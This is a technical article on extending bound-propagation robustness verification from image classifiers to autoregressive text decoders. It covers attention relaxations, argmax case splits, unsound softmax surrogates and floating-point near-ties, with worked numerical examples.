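# Bound propagation through text decoders: argmax, sampling and autoregressive unrolling

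## What does bound propagation do, and how far does it get in a text decoder?

Bound propagation proves facts about a neural network over a whole region of inputs at once, whereas testing runs the network on one input at a time and can cover only finitely many. The method starts from a region, such as every vector within a small distance of a given one, and computes limits on each layer's values that hold for every input in the region. If the limits on the last layer rule out a wrong answer, no input in the region produces one. Researchers developed the method mainly for image classifiers, where the usual question is whether a change too small to see can alter the label.

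The problem becomes harder when a generative model sits between the region and the classifier. Suppose a decoder turns a latent vector (a list of numbers that encodes some content) into text, and a classifier labels the text, say as "polite" or "rude". The task is to prove that every text the decoder produces from a region of latent vectors gets the same label. The same problem arises for a language model whose prompt embeddings, the vectors that represent the words of the prompt, vary inside a region. Working proofs of this kind exist for image decoders. With text decoders, most of the difficulty comes from picking discrete tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeding each one back into the next step, but some comes earlier, from the network that scores the tokens.

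### Interval bounds and linear bounds

A neural network alternates weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two ReLU neurons are enough to show how the bounds work.

Let the latent input be a single number z between −1 and 1. The neurons are h₁ = ReLU(z + 2) and h₂ = ReLU(2z + 1), and the output is m = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5. Here m is the margin, the score of the right label minus the score of its rival, so the predicted label is right whenever m is positive. The margin rises from 1.5 at z = −1 to 2 at z = −0.5, then falls to 0.5 at z = 1. Its true range is therefore [0.5, 2], and the predicted label is right for every z in the interval.

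Interval bounds keep only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Since z + 2 lies in [1, 3], so does h₁. Since 2z + 1 lies in [−1, 3], h₂ lies in [0, 3]. The lower bound on m combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which gives 1 − 3 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the label remains unproved. No input yields −1.5, because h₁ equals 1 only at z = −1 and h₂ equals 3 only at z = 1, but interval arithmetic does not track that both neurons depend on the same z.

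Linear bounds retain it. CROWN and DeepPoly, the two best-known verifiers of this type, enclose every neuron between two linear functions of earlier neurons and substitute backwards until only the input remains. The input of h₁ is always positive, so h₁ = z + 2 exactly. The input of h₂, call it a, runs from −1 to 3, and there the ReLU has a kink. Above the kink the verifier draws the straight line that joins the end points, 0.75(a + 1), which in terms of z is 1.5z + 1.5. Below it, any line αa with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do. The usual rule, as Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, describe it, takes slope 0 if the negative part of the interval is longer than the positive part and slope 1 otherwise. Here that gives h₂ ≥ 2z + 1. Substitution yields

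m ≥ (z + 2) − (1.5z + 1.5) + 0.5 = 1 − 0.5z ≥ 0.5,

which proves the label. The upper bound comes out as m ≤ 1.5 − z ≤ 2.5, somewhat above the truth. A slope of ½ in place of 1 brings it down to exactly 2, which is why newer verifiers such as α-CROWN treat the slopes as free parameters and optimise them.

| Method | Range computed for m | Proves m > 0? | Proves m < 2.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | [−1.5, 3.5] | no | no |
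| Linear bounds, usual slope | [0.5, 2.5] | yes | no |
| Linear bounds, slope ½ | [0.5, 2] | yes | yes |
| True range | [0.5, 2] | | |

Every method in the table is sound, meaning it never certifies a property that fails for some input in the region. The methods differ in tightness, which is how close the computed range comes to the true one. A sound bound can still be too loose to prove anything, like the interval bound here. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. Bound propagation alone is not complete, but branch and bound can make it complete for ReLU networks by cutting the region into pieces. Cutting the toy network's region at z = −0.5, where h₂ switches on, makes the network linear on each side, so the bounds become exact. In a large network, each uncertain neuron may double the number of pieces, so the running time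 can grow exponentially.

A failed proof can therefore mean either that the network is fragile or that the bound is loose, and the verifier's output does not show which. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. For one digit classifier, linear-programming relaxations, a family that includes bound propagation, certified 1% of the test images. A tighter but more computationally demanding relaxation certified 88% on the same network, so most of the earlier failures were due to loose bounds.

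### Why the recipe works for images

An image decoder consists of the same kinds of layers as an image classifier, so the two can be joined and treated as one network. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, fed the generator's output into the classifier and asked for what share of latent vectors the label stays correct throughout a small ball around the vector. They judged this out of reach for verification tools at the time, because a single check on a medium-sized network took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes, and a decent estimate needed tens of thousands of checks. They searched for counterexamples instead.

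Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, got proofs by narrowing the region to a straight line segment in latent space. The segment joins the encodings of two pictures, such as a photograph of a face and its mirror image, and points along it decode to the same head at intermediate angles. Their verifier, ApproxLine, checks whether a detector for an attribute such as baldness or youth gives the same answer for every image decoded from the segment.

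Ordinary relaxations fail on this task because the decoder maps the straight segment in latent space to a curve in image space. Any convex set that contains the curve also contains the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end images, which does not look like a face, and the proof would have to cover that average too. ApproxLine follows the curve itself. A weighted sum maps a segment to a segment, and a ReLU layer bends a segment only where some coordinate crosses zero, so the verifier cuts the segment at those points and maps the end points of each piece through the layer. Doing this at every layer is exact, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. ApproxLine therefore replaces runs of short neighbouring pieces with a single box that contains them, and propagates the box with interval arithmetic.

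Mirman and his co-authors work through a two-dimensional example. A chain of four segments has corners at (1, 2), (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and (3.5, 2), and the segments carry probabilities of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The ReLU sets negative coordinates to zero and cuts two segments in half, which leaves six pieces. ApproxLine encloses five of them in the box with opposite corners (0, 2) and (1, 4.5), gives the box their total probability of 0.6, and keeps the sixth as a segment. After the last layer, the entire box lies on the correct side of the decision boundary, but the segment has a point on the wrong side. This proves that the detector is right on at least 60% of the latent segment. Probability is uniform along the remaining segment, so one can also measure what fraction of it lies on the correct side and tighten the bound.

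ApproxLine bounded the average share of consistent answers to within 0.002 in under 30 seconds on photographs of celebrities, using a decoder of 74,128 neurons and a detector of 24,676. Tracking all the pieces exactly often ran out of GPU memory, and a convex method was the fastest but proved nothing. For the turning head, ApproxLine proved 32 of 40 attributes constant along the whole segment in the worst case. When the latent vector moved in the direction that adds a moustache, it proved 30 of 40 constant and showed that the "no beard" answer held on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment. These results are strong, but they cover a one-dimensional region. There is less work on higher-dimensional regions, though Dathathri and colleagues bounded how far an image decoder's output can move over a box of inputs, and their bound was close to the worst violation that an attack could find.

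The argument works by composition. To show that the decoder and classifier together map a region X into a set of good answers Z, it suffices to find a set Y such that the decoder maps X into Y and the classifier maps Y into Z. With images, Y can be a union of boxes and segments in pixel space, which can be propagated through the classifier's layers just as they were through the decoder's. By continuity, the set of images shrinks as the latent region shrinks, so a label with a positive margin at the centre can be proved on some small enough region.

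### How a text decoder writes

An autoregressive text decoder produces its output one token at a time. Each step has four parts.

1. **Logits.** The network takes the latent vector or the prompt, together with the prefix (the tokens produced so far), and computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a typical vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.
2. **Token choice.** Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit, the argmax. Sampling converts the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random.
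3. **Embedding lookup.** A table holds one fixed vector for each token. The decoder fetches the row that belongs to the chosen token.
4. **Feedback.** That vector joins the input of the next step, and the process repeats until the decoder chooses a special end token or reaches a length limit.

Given a latent vector z and a prefix y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, greedy decoding computes the logits F(z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) and sets yₜ to their argmax. The function F is continuous in z, and bound propagation applies to it as to any other network. The argmax, however, jumps from one token to another when the two largest logits cross.

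The region enters this loop in two ways. A change in z may change an early token, and with it everything that follows. The decoder also takes z as input at every step, so a change in z can affect later steps directly, even if no token has changed.

Transformers, the architecture of most current text decoders, move information between positions through attention heads. A head computes a query vector q at the current position, and a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ at every position j that it can read. The score of position j is the product q·kⱼ divided by a constant. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by the sum of them all, which gives weights aⱼ that add up to 1. The head outputs the sum of the values weighted by aⱼ. In a causal decoder, a position can read only itself and the positions before it. If a separate encoder supplies z, the decoder has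 cross-attention heads whose keys and values are computed from z. If the prompt is instead at the start of the sequence, the decoder stores the prompt's keys and values in a cache, and the heads at every later position read from it.

Suppose the bounds have proved what the first nine tokens are. The embeddings of these tokens are then exact vectors. The tenth step still needs a full propagation with z as a variable, because its attention heads use keys and values that depend on z. The cached states of the nine tokens are also uncertain from the second layer up, because attention in the first layer has mixed in information from the perturbed prompt. If a verifier stores these states as plain intervals, it loses the fact that they all depend on the same z, as interval arithmetic did with the two neurons above. Storing them as linear functions of z avoids part of that loss but takes more memory.

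### Bounding attention

Every logit in a transformer depends on operations that a plain ReLU network lacks. In a ReLU network, the verifier only multiplies uncertain numbers by known weights. Attention also multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and both factors in each product may be uncertain.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented the first verifier for this architecture. For a product xy with x in [lₓ, uₓ] and y in [l_y, u_y], they start from the fact that (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) cannot be negative. Multiplying out gives the linear lower bound

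xy ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·l_y,

and the same trick with (x − lₓ)(u_y − y) gives the upper bound xy ≤ u_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·u_y. For the softmax, they bound each exponential from above by a chord and from below by a tangent, do likewise for the reciprocal of the sum, and treat the division as one more product.

If x and y both lie in [0, 2], the upper bound on their product is 2x. At x = y = 1 the product is 1 and the bound is 2, while at x = 2, y = 0 the product is 0 and the bound is 4. An equally valid upper bound, 2y, comes from the opposite corner of the square and is exact at x = 2, y = 0. Neither bound is tighter everywhere, and taking the smaller of the two at each point gives a bound that is not linear. A query–key score is the sum of many such products, 64 in each head of GPT-2 small, and the errors in their bounds add up too.

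Liu and colleagues improve on this by combining the two planes. They write the smaller of the bounds U₁ and U₂ as U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂), which reduces the problem to the well-studied one of bounding a ReLU from below with a line. A line of slope α yields the mixed bound (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂, and setting α = 0 gives the 2020 bound. Their tool, BuFFeT, has two versions. One sets each α to 0 or 1 by the interval rule given above. The other optimizes all the α values by gradient descent to raise the lower bound on the final margin.

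Further work has tightened the bounds on the softmax and solved one sub-problem exactly. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the linear bounds with curved ones and proves that the curved ones are tighter. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) finds the lowest softmax-weighted sum possible when each score can vary freely within its own interval. It proves that the minimum lies at a corner of the box of scores, and that the only corners to check are those where the m lowest-valued positions take their highest scores and the rest take their lowest, for each m.

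For example, suppose there are three positions with values −1, 0 and 1, and each exponentiated score lies between 1 and 2. The four candidates are 0/3, −1/4, −1/5 and 0/6, so the exact minimum is −0.25. With K positions, there are K + 1 candidates to check instead of 2ᴷ corners. No sound method that uses only the score intervals can give a tighter bound, so any improvement has to use how the scores vary together or with the values.

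The improvement in certified results can be large. On a small attention model that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, with images split into 16 tokens and pixels allowed to change by up to 0.03, the share of certified images rose from 20.3% with CROWN to 77.8%. Two other results from the same experiments are more relevant to text. When pixels could change by up to 0.02, the certified share was 91.6% for the two-digit task but only 12.9% with all ten digits as labels. Part of that gap comes from the harder task, but the verifier must also prove that the correct label outscores nine others instead of one. On synthetic attention problems, the certified share fell from 18% with 4 tokens to 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32 or more, even though the softmax bound was exact for the score intervals it received.

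Researchers disagree somewhat about what makes attention hard to verify. Rezazadeh and Davoodi say transformers are harder to verify than earlier networks because of softmax attention. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, attributes the difficulty to the product of query and key. He proves that when the query varies and the tokens range over boxes, finding the exact worst case of a single head is NP-hard even with two tokens, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. With a fixed query, the exact worst case can be computed efficiently, softmax included. The collapse on long synthetic sequences fits his account, since score intervals discard the information about how query and keys move together. A small comparison by Liu and colleagues gives weak evidence for the softmax explanation, though it does not contradict Ataei's theorem. On a three-layer sentiment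 model at one fixed radius, the better softmax bound of Wei and colleagues raised the proved margin by 1.18%, the better product bound raised it by 0.46%, and both together raised it by 1.61%.

Ataei's easy case occurs in text decoding when the prefix is certain. The newest token then enters the first layer as an exact vector, so the first head to attend to the perturbed prompt or latent has a fixed query. One could compute that head's worst case exactly once the vectors it attends to are enclosed in boxes or ellipsoids. This advantage is lost after that layer because the next query depends on z.

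A method that relaxes one operation at a time allows for the worst case of each operation separately, even when no single input attains them all. Ataei also found that his certificate, which treats the whole attention head as one optimisation problem, was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN on every head of GPT-2 small, typically by a factor of four to twenty. This result covers single heads, each with its own perturbed input, and does not yet bound a logit at the end of twelve layers.

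### What is left by the time the logits arrive

The looseness of the bounds compounds with each layer. Shi and colleagues measured this on sentiment classifiers with one to three layers, trained on restaurant and business reviews (Yelp) and film reviews (SST). They let one word embedding move in any direction and searched for the largest distance at which they could still prove that the label stayed the same. For comparison, they searched the vocabulary for the nearest word that flips the label when substituted. The figures below are Euclidean distances averaged over ten sentences.

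| Dataset | Layers | Nearest word that flips the label | Radius proved, linear bounds | Radius proved, interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 0.00031 |
| Yelp | 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 0.00000022 |
| Yelp | 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 0.00000000071 |
| SST | 1 | 0.658 | 0.454 | 0.00027 |
| SST | 2 | 0.628 | 0.315 | 0.00000038 |
| SST | 3 | 0.590 | 0.173 | 0.00000000067 |

The distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changes with depth, so the deeper models do not appear more fragile. But the proved radius shrinks as layers are added. With linear bounds on Yelp, it falls from 48% of that distance to 7%. With interval bounds, it shrinks by a factor of several hundred or more with each added layer and is useless after the first. The comparison is a little unfair to the verifier, because a vector that belongs to no word may flip the label at a shorter distance. The true safe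 radius lies between the proved radius and the distance to the nearest harmful word. The models were also easier to verify than real ones. Shi and colleagues removed the variance term from layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside each layer, because it loosened the bounds. They left out large pretrained models such as BERT because these were too hard to verify tightly with the methods of the day.

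Six years later, model sizes have grown modestly. Liu and colleagues tested transformers with one, two, three and six layers, each with eight heads and a hidden size of 512, and TinyBERT, a compressed language model with four layers and twelve heads. They trained each on both datasets, giving ten models, and ran 140 tasks per model. In each task, a single word embedding moves within a ball, with distance measured as the sum of absolute changes. With one layer, the new bounds gained little over those of 2020. With six layers, the provable radius was up to 1.8 times as large with the fixed rule and up to 3.6 times with optimised slopes. For TinyBERT, it was up to about 2.7 times as large. On a few tasks, the fixed rule did worse than the older method. Optimised slopes also make the search for the largest provable radius slow, averaging 973.5 seconds for the six-layer film-review model, against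 11.4 for the baseline.

All these experiments use encoders that read a complete sentence and choose between two labels. The radii indicate how loose the bounds are on a forward pass. A decoder's forward pass uses the same operations, so its bounds should be similarly loose at equal depth and width. Liu and colleagues raise the concern that a ball around a word embedding may contain hardly any real words, which makes a guarantee over the ball less meaningful. This matters less for decoders with a latent input, because the decoder accepts every point of a latent region and turns it into text.

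The heavy computation described so far is common to transformer verification in general, and better relaxations or faster hardware reduce it. Text decoding adds to it in ordinary ways. The verifier has to bound one forward pass per token, over a sequence that grows by one position each time. Shi and colleagues found that such dependencies between positions make pure backward substitution much slower. On reduced one-word tasks from Yelp, it took 141.4 seconds, against 24.0 for a mixed scheme that carries linear functions of the perturbed words forward through attention, with nearly identical bounds. A decoder with 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary also has 49,999 margins over rival tokens to keep positive at every step, whereas a sentiment classifier has only one margin.

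Token choice then adds a different kind of difficulty. At the end of a pass, the verifier has a lower bound on the leading token's margin over each rival. If all these bounds are positive, the proof is finished for a classifier, but a decoder has further tokens to generate, and if any margin may be negative, the next token is uncertain and the next pass has to start from more than one prefix. A tighter relaxation of attention can't rule out a second token that some input in the region actually produces.

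## What happens to sound bounds when they reach the argmax?

The argmax divides the input region into cells, one for each token that has the highest logit somewhere in the region. Throughout the cell of token i, the decoder passes the same embedding eᵢ to the next step. On the boundary between two cells, the two highest logits are equal, and an input that crosses it switches the embedding directly from eᵢ to eⱼ. Agarwal, Angell and colleagues (2026) encounter these jumps in *BOReFT*, where they search a space of codes that steer a frozen language model. Under greedy decoding, the score of the resulting text is piecewise constant in the code.

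A verifier must therefore determine which cells the region touches and pass the result on to the next part of the computation.

### The candidate set

Suppose bound propagation has produced bounds on the logits ℓ₁, …, ℓ_V over the region. The verifier excludes token i if the lower bound on ℓⱼ − ℓᵢ is positive for some token j. Token j then has a higher logit than i at every input in the region, so the argmax never selects i. The remaining tokens form the candidate set.

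Loose bounds cannot make this rule unsound. If token i wins at some input, then ℓⱼ − ℓᵢ is at most zero there for every j, so no sound lower bound on that difference can be positive. At worst, the verifier excludes nothing and the candidate set is the whole vocabulary, which is valid but uninformative.

The verifier should bound the difference between two logits directly, because bounding each logit separately loses track of the variables they share. For example, if the logits are 3 + z and 2 + z, with z between −1 and 1, their ranges are [2, 4] and [1, 3], which overlap even though the first logit is always larger by exactly 1.

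A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 2.5 billion ordered pairs, but the verifier can skip most of them, since skipping a comparison can only leave extra tokens in the set. For example, it can compare each token only with the winner at the centre of the region. *CSV-Decode* (2025), a method for speeding up ordinary text generation, suggests a way to avoid more comparisons. It groups tokens with similar output weights and uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound the highest logit in each group. If h is the last hidden state, μ the centre of the group and R the largest distance from μ to any member's weight vector, no logit in the group exceeds μ·h + R‖h‖ (leaving out bias terms). *CSV-Decode* applies this bound to one hidden state at a time. For a whole region, a verifier could take a strong token j with weight vector wⱼ and compute a lower bound on (wⱼ − μ)·h − R‖h‖ over all reachable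 h. If that bound is positive, the verifier can drop the entire group.

Even with exact bounds, the pairwise rule can keep a token that never wins. Suppose three tokens have logits z, −z and −0.1, where z again lies between −1 and 1. The larger of the first two logits is |z|, so the third token always loses. But the first logit is below −0.1 at z = −1 and the second is below −0.1 at z = 1, so no single rival beats the third token everywhere. Splitting the region at z = 0 solves the problem. Alternatively, the verifier can check that the largest of the differences ℓⱼ − ℓᵢ is positive at every input, even if the best j varies. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) turns such "at least one of these holds" conditions into a max-pooling layer on top of the network, which a complete verifier can handle like any other layer.

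*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applies the same idea outside text, to a control system. It joins an image generator to a neural controller, divides the system's states into cells and computes the set of actions possible in each cell.

### A two-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A with logit z and B with logit 0. The decoder picks A when z is positive and B when z is negative. The region −0.1 ≤ z ≤ 0.3 contains the tie at z = 0, so the candidate set correctly includes both tokens. The embedding e is +1 for A and −1 for B. The rest of the network turns e into a score, and a positive score means the text is safe.

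Suppose first that the score is |e| − 0.5. The two tokens have embeddings e = 1 and e = −1, and both score 0.5, so the text is safe for every z. An interval verifier encloses the embeddings in their hull, [−1, 1]. That interval contains e = 0, which scores −0.5, so the verifier computes a range of [−0.5, 0.5] and cannot prove the text safe. A case split proves it safe by computing the score of each token separately.

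If the score is reversed to 0.5 − |e|, both tokens score −0.5 and the text is never safe. A verifier might replace the argmax with the softmax and pass on the probability-weighted average of the two embeddings. The probability of A is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so the average is tanh(z/2). Over the region, this average stays between −0.05 and 0.149, so the score is at least 0.35 and the verifier would certify a decoder that fails on every input.

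| Treatment of the token choice | Computed range of \|e\| − 0.5 (truth: 0.5) | Computed range of 0.5 − \|e\| (truth: −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval hull | [−0.5, 0.5], no proof | [−0.5, 0.5], no proof |
| Softmax average | [−0.5, −0.35], wrong | [0.35, 0.5], false certificate |
| Case split | 0.5, proved safe | −0.5, proved unsafe |

The hull is sound and too loose. The softmax average gives narrow ranges, but they are ranges for a different decoder.

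### Why every convex set is loose at a tie

Any other sound convex set has the same defect as the interval [−1, 1]. If the region contains inputs on both sides of a tie, a sound set must contain both embeddings, and a convex set that contains two points also contains the segment between them. Shrinking the region doesn't help, because the segment in the example still has length 2 even when z is restricted to values within a millionth of zero. With an image decoder, by contrast, the set of outputs shrinks with the region.

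The segment remains even when we keep track of z. The tightest convex set containing the possible pairs (z, e) is a trapezoid with corners (−0.1, −1), (0, −1), (0.3, 1) and (0, 1). It is tighter than the interval at the edges of the region, since it forces e to equal 1 at z = 0.3, but at z = 0 it still allows every value from −1 to 1. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) proves that the best convex relaxation of any bounded function is the closed convex hull of its graph, so no choice of linear bounds can be tighter for this step.

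The hull is enough to prove safety when the embeddings with a positive score form a convex set, because any blend of safe embeddings is then also safe. For example, if the score is e + 2, the interval [−1, 1] gives [1, 3], which proves safety without a case split. There is no reason to expect this convexity from the later layers of a transformer. They process embeddings of real tokens, and a point halfway between two embeddings may produce logits that neither would.

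### Softmax, straight-through and Gumbel-softmax surrogates

Lowering the softmax temperature T brings the surrogate closer to the real decoder, but it loosens the results of a verifier that relies on slopes. Dividing the logits by T turns the average embedding into tanh(z/(2T)), which approaches the true jump as T goes to zero. The slope at the tie is 1/(2T), so it rises from 0.5 at T = 1 to 50 at T = 0.01.

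Sharpening also does not make the surrogate sound. At any temperature T, the average embedding is zero at z = 0 and lies between −0.5 and 0.5 when |z| < T ln 3. On any region within that range, the surrogate again makes 0.5 − |e| positive and yields a false certificate. The range extends about 1.1 on each side of the tie at T = 1 and about 0.011 at T = 0.01.

A verifier could make the surrogate sound by adding a bound on its error. If the leading token's logit exceeds every other by at least m, the other tokens have a combined probability of at most (V − 1)·exp(−m/T), and the average embedding is close to the leading token's. But that margin already rules out every other token, so the verifier can use the leading token's exact embedding instead of the surrogate. Near a tie between two tokens, the error is half the distance between their embeddings, and a bound that allows for it again includes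 the whole segment between them.

Training needs gradients, but the gradient of the argmax is zero inside each cell and undefined on the boundary, so training uses a surrogate. The straight-through estimator runs the real argmax in the forward pass, then computes gradients as if the decoder had used a smooth function such as the softmax. The Gumbel-softmax is a surrogate for sampling tokens. Adding independent Gumbel noise to every logit and taking the argmax draws each token with exactly its softmax probability. The Gumbel-softmax replaces that argmax with a softmax at temperature T.

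Both methods give an optimiser a direction that tends to improve the model, but neither bounds the real decoder's output across the region, as a certificate must. The straight-through value is correct at the input on which the decoder ran, but its gradient comes from the softmax. In the two-token example at T = 1, the softmax slope never exceeds 0.5. Using that slope as a bound, one would conclude that e stays above 0.8 as z moves from 0.3, where e = 1, to −0.1. The real decoder produces e = −1 at z = −0.1. The Gumbel-softmax output at a positive temperature is always a blend of tokens, so bounds on it describe vectors that the real decoder never feeds back.

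Surrogates can still help refute a claim. An attack can follow their gradients to a candidate input and then run the real decoder on it. If the decoded text violates the property, the counterexample is valid no matter how the attack found it. A verifier can also use surrogates to decide which case to examine first, since the order does not affect soundness.

### Exact encoding by case split

The case split extends to any number of candidates. For each candidate i, the verifier restricts the region to inputs where ℓᵢ ≥ ℓⱼ for every other candidate j, sets the embedding to eᵢ and bounds the rest of the computation. If the property holds in every case, it holds on the whole region, because every input in the region belongs to at least one case.

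Restricting the region matters because the later layers usually depend on z as well as on the token. Let the score in the two-token example be e·z + 0.05. When the decoder picks A, z is positive and the score is z + 0.05. When it picks B, z is negative and the score is −z + 0.05. The score is therefore at least 0.05 in both cases. A verifier that fixes the token but lets z range over the whole region finds lower bounds of −0.05 for A and −0.25 for B, so it can't prove that the score is positive in either case. If it restricts z to [0, 0.3] for A and to [−0.1, 0] for B, both lower bounds rise to 0.05.

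In a real decoder, each cell is a union of polyhedra (for a ReLU network) or a region with a curved boundary (for a transformer) rather than an interval. The verifier then has to enclose the cell, for instance by adding linear bounds on ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ as constraints on the input. The enclosures may overlap, which makes the bounds looser but keeps them sound.

Binary variables express the same split as an optimisation problem. Bunel and colleagues describe such an encoding for the ReLU, in which a variable δ equal to 0 or 1 states whether the neuron is off or on. Known limits on the neuron's input switch the matching linear constraints on or off. In the two-token example, the token choice becomes

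z ≤ 0.3δ,  z ≥ −0.1(1 − δ),  e = 2δ − 1.

With δ = 1, these constraints leave z in [0, 0.3] and set e to 1. With δ = 0, they leave z in [−0.1, 0] and set e to −1. For a larger candidate set, each token gets its own variable δᵢ, and exactly one of them equals 1. The constraint ℓᵢ ≥ ℓⱼ − Mᵢⱼ(1 − δᵢ) ensures that no other candidate has a larger logit than the chosen token. Here Mᵢⱼ is an upper bound on ℓⱼ − ℓᵢ, which bound propagation can supply. If δ can take fractional values, the two-token constraints describe exactly the trapezoid above.

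Branch and bound starts from relaxed problems like this one. The algorithm of Bunel and colleagues computes a lower bound on the score. If the bound is positive, it discards the problem as proved. Otherwise, it splits the problem and tries again on the parts. Each split either divides the input region or fixes one ReLU as on or off. A verifier for a text decoder would also need splits that fix the token. Dividing the input region doesn't remove a tie unless the cuts follow the boundary between the cells. Otherwise, some piece contains inputs from both sides, and its hull is as wide as before.

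The argmax step in a decoder cannot be rewritten as a combination of linear layers and ReLUs, as max-pooling can in classifier verification. Max-pooling outputs the largest of several numbers, which changes continuously with the input. The argmax instead selects a token, and the embedding passed to the next step jumps when the winning token changes. A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot reproduce that jump. Classifier verification avoids the problem because it ends at the logits, where "label y wins" is a list of linear inequalities.

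Beam search makes the same kind of selection over whole sequences. Greedy decoding keeps only the best continuation at each step, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it is likely to prune good sequences early. Beam search keeps the k partial texts with the highest total log-probability, so a verifier can exclude a partial text if at least k others provably score higher at every input. This comparison is harder than in greedy decoding, where the candidate tokens follow the same prefix and share a softmax denominator that cancels when one subtracts their log-probabilities. Texts with different prefixes have different denominators, which the verifier must also bound.

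### Near-ties in deployed decoders

All the arguments above treat logits as real numbers. Deployed decoders use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds back to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added next. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same answer.

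The order changes between runs because servers process many requests together. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that GPU routines choose how to divide a sum based on the batch size, which depends on what other requests have arrived. Willison (2025) quotes a paper from Thinking Machines Lab that calls this varying load the primary reason nearly all hosted language models give inconsistent answers.

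When two tokens are nearly tied, these differences can change which one is chosen. Yuan and colleagues show two greedy runs of one model on the same question. In the first, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In the second, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The chosen token feeds back into the model, and the two answers differ from that point on.

Exact ties also occur, although in real arithmetic they usually make up a vanishingly small part of the region. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two distinct logits can easily round to the same value. Du, Khan and colleagues (*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, 2026) ran the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama on 100 mathematics problems in BF16 and in FP16, a 16-bit format with three more bits of precision. The outputs differed on 59 problems. In 30 of those, the two leading BF16 logits were exactly equal at the step where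 the outputs first differed. In a matched group of outputs that agreed, the median margin was about 5.9.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how large the gap between the two leading logits must be to keep batching from changing the chosen token. They ran a small Qwen model in FP16 on 32,640 prediction steps, first with each sequence alone and then in batches of 32. The token changed at 62 steps, all of them among the 1,405 where the gap was less than 0.05. The 99.9th percentile of the change in the gap was 0.047 in FP16 and 0.375 in BF16, eight times as large, as expected because BF16 has three fewer significand bits. In FP32 no token changed. They advise a gap of more than twice the percentile, in case the leading logit falls and its rival rises by the full amount. Since the percentile already measures the change in the gap, the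 doubling provides some slack.

This measured threshold is not a proof, because one step in a thousand exceeds the 99.9th percentile by definition and the measurements depend on details that users rarely check. With sequences of 384 tokens in BF16, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap at more than half of the steps, while batches of 32 changed none, so a test using only batches of 32 would have suggested that the model was deterministic. *MarginGate* (2026), a method that recomputes only the steps with small margins, needed a larger threshold for one model because the tokens that changed had more widely spread logits.

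Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a verifier can be sound for the real-number network but unsound for the deployed one. Interval bounds do cover the floating-point output if the verifier performs the operations in the same order and precision as the deployed network and rounds outwards. If the deployed network may perform them in any order, its output can fall outside the verifier's interval for some inputs and orders.

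Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, gives a certificate that does not depend on the order. Let L be the most that a margin can change per unit of distance in the input. In real arithmetic, a margin larger than L·ε at input x guarantees the same label everywhere within distance ε. Murray requires

margin at x > L·ε + E_centre + E_ball.

Here, E_centre bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E_ball bounds it at every other input in the region. Murray also searched for failures of an older certifier that assumes real arithmetic. He found false certificates for 32-bit image classifiers at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, and for the same models in 16-bit arithmetic at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³. He found none in the ordinary 32-bit models at the radii normally used for these classifiers, so rounding is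 a minor concern for them at that precision. It is more serious for language models, which usually run in 16-bit formats and choose hundreds of tokens in one answer.

For a text decoder, let η be a bound on how far rounding can move the difference between two logits at any input in the region. The candidate rule then excludes token i only if the lower bound on ℓⱼ − ℓᵢ exceeds η instead of zero. The case split must allow token i wherever ℓᵢ ≥ ℓⱼ − η, so neighbouring cells overlap in a strip around each tie. With the score e·z + 0.05 and η = 0.01, the decoder may still pick A at z = −0.01 or B at z = 0.01. This lowers the bound on the score from 0.05 to 0.04 (ignoring rounding in the score itself), and the proof still holds. A proof that relies on A being the only possible token fails if z can come within 0.01 of zero.

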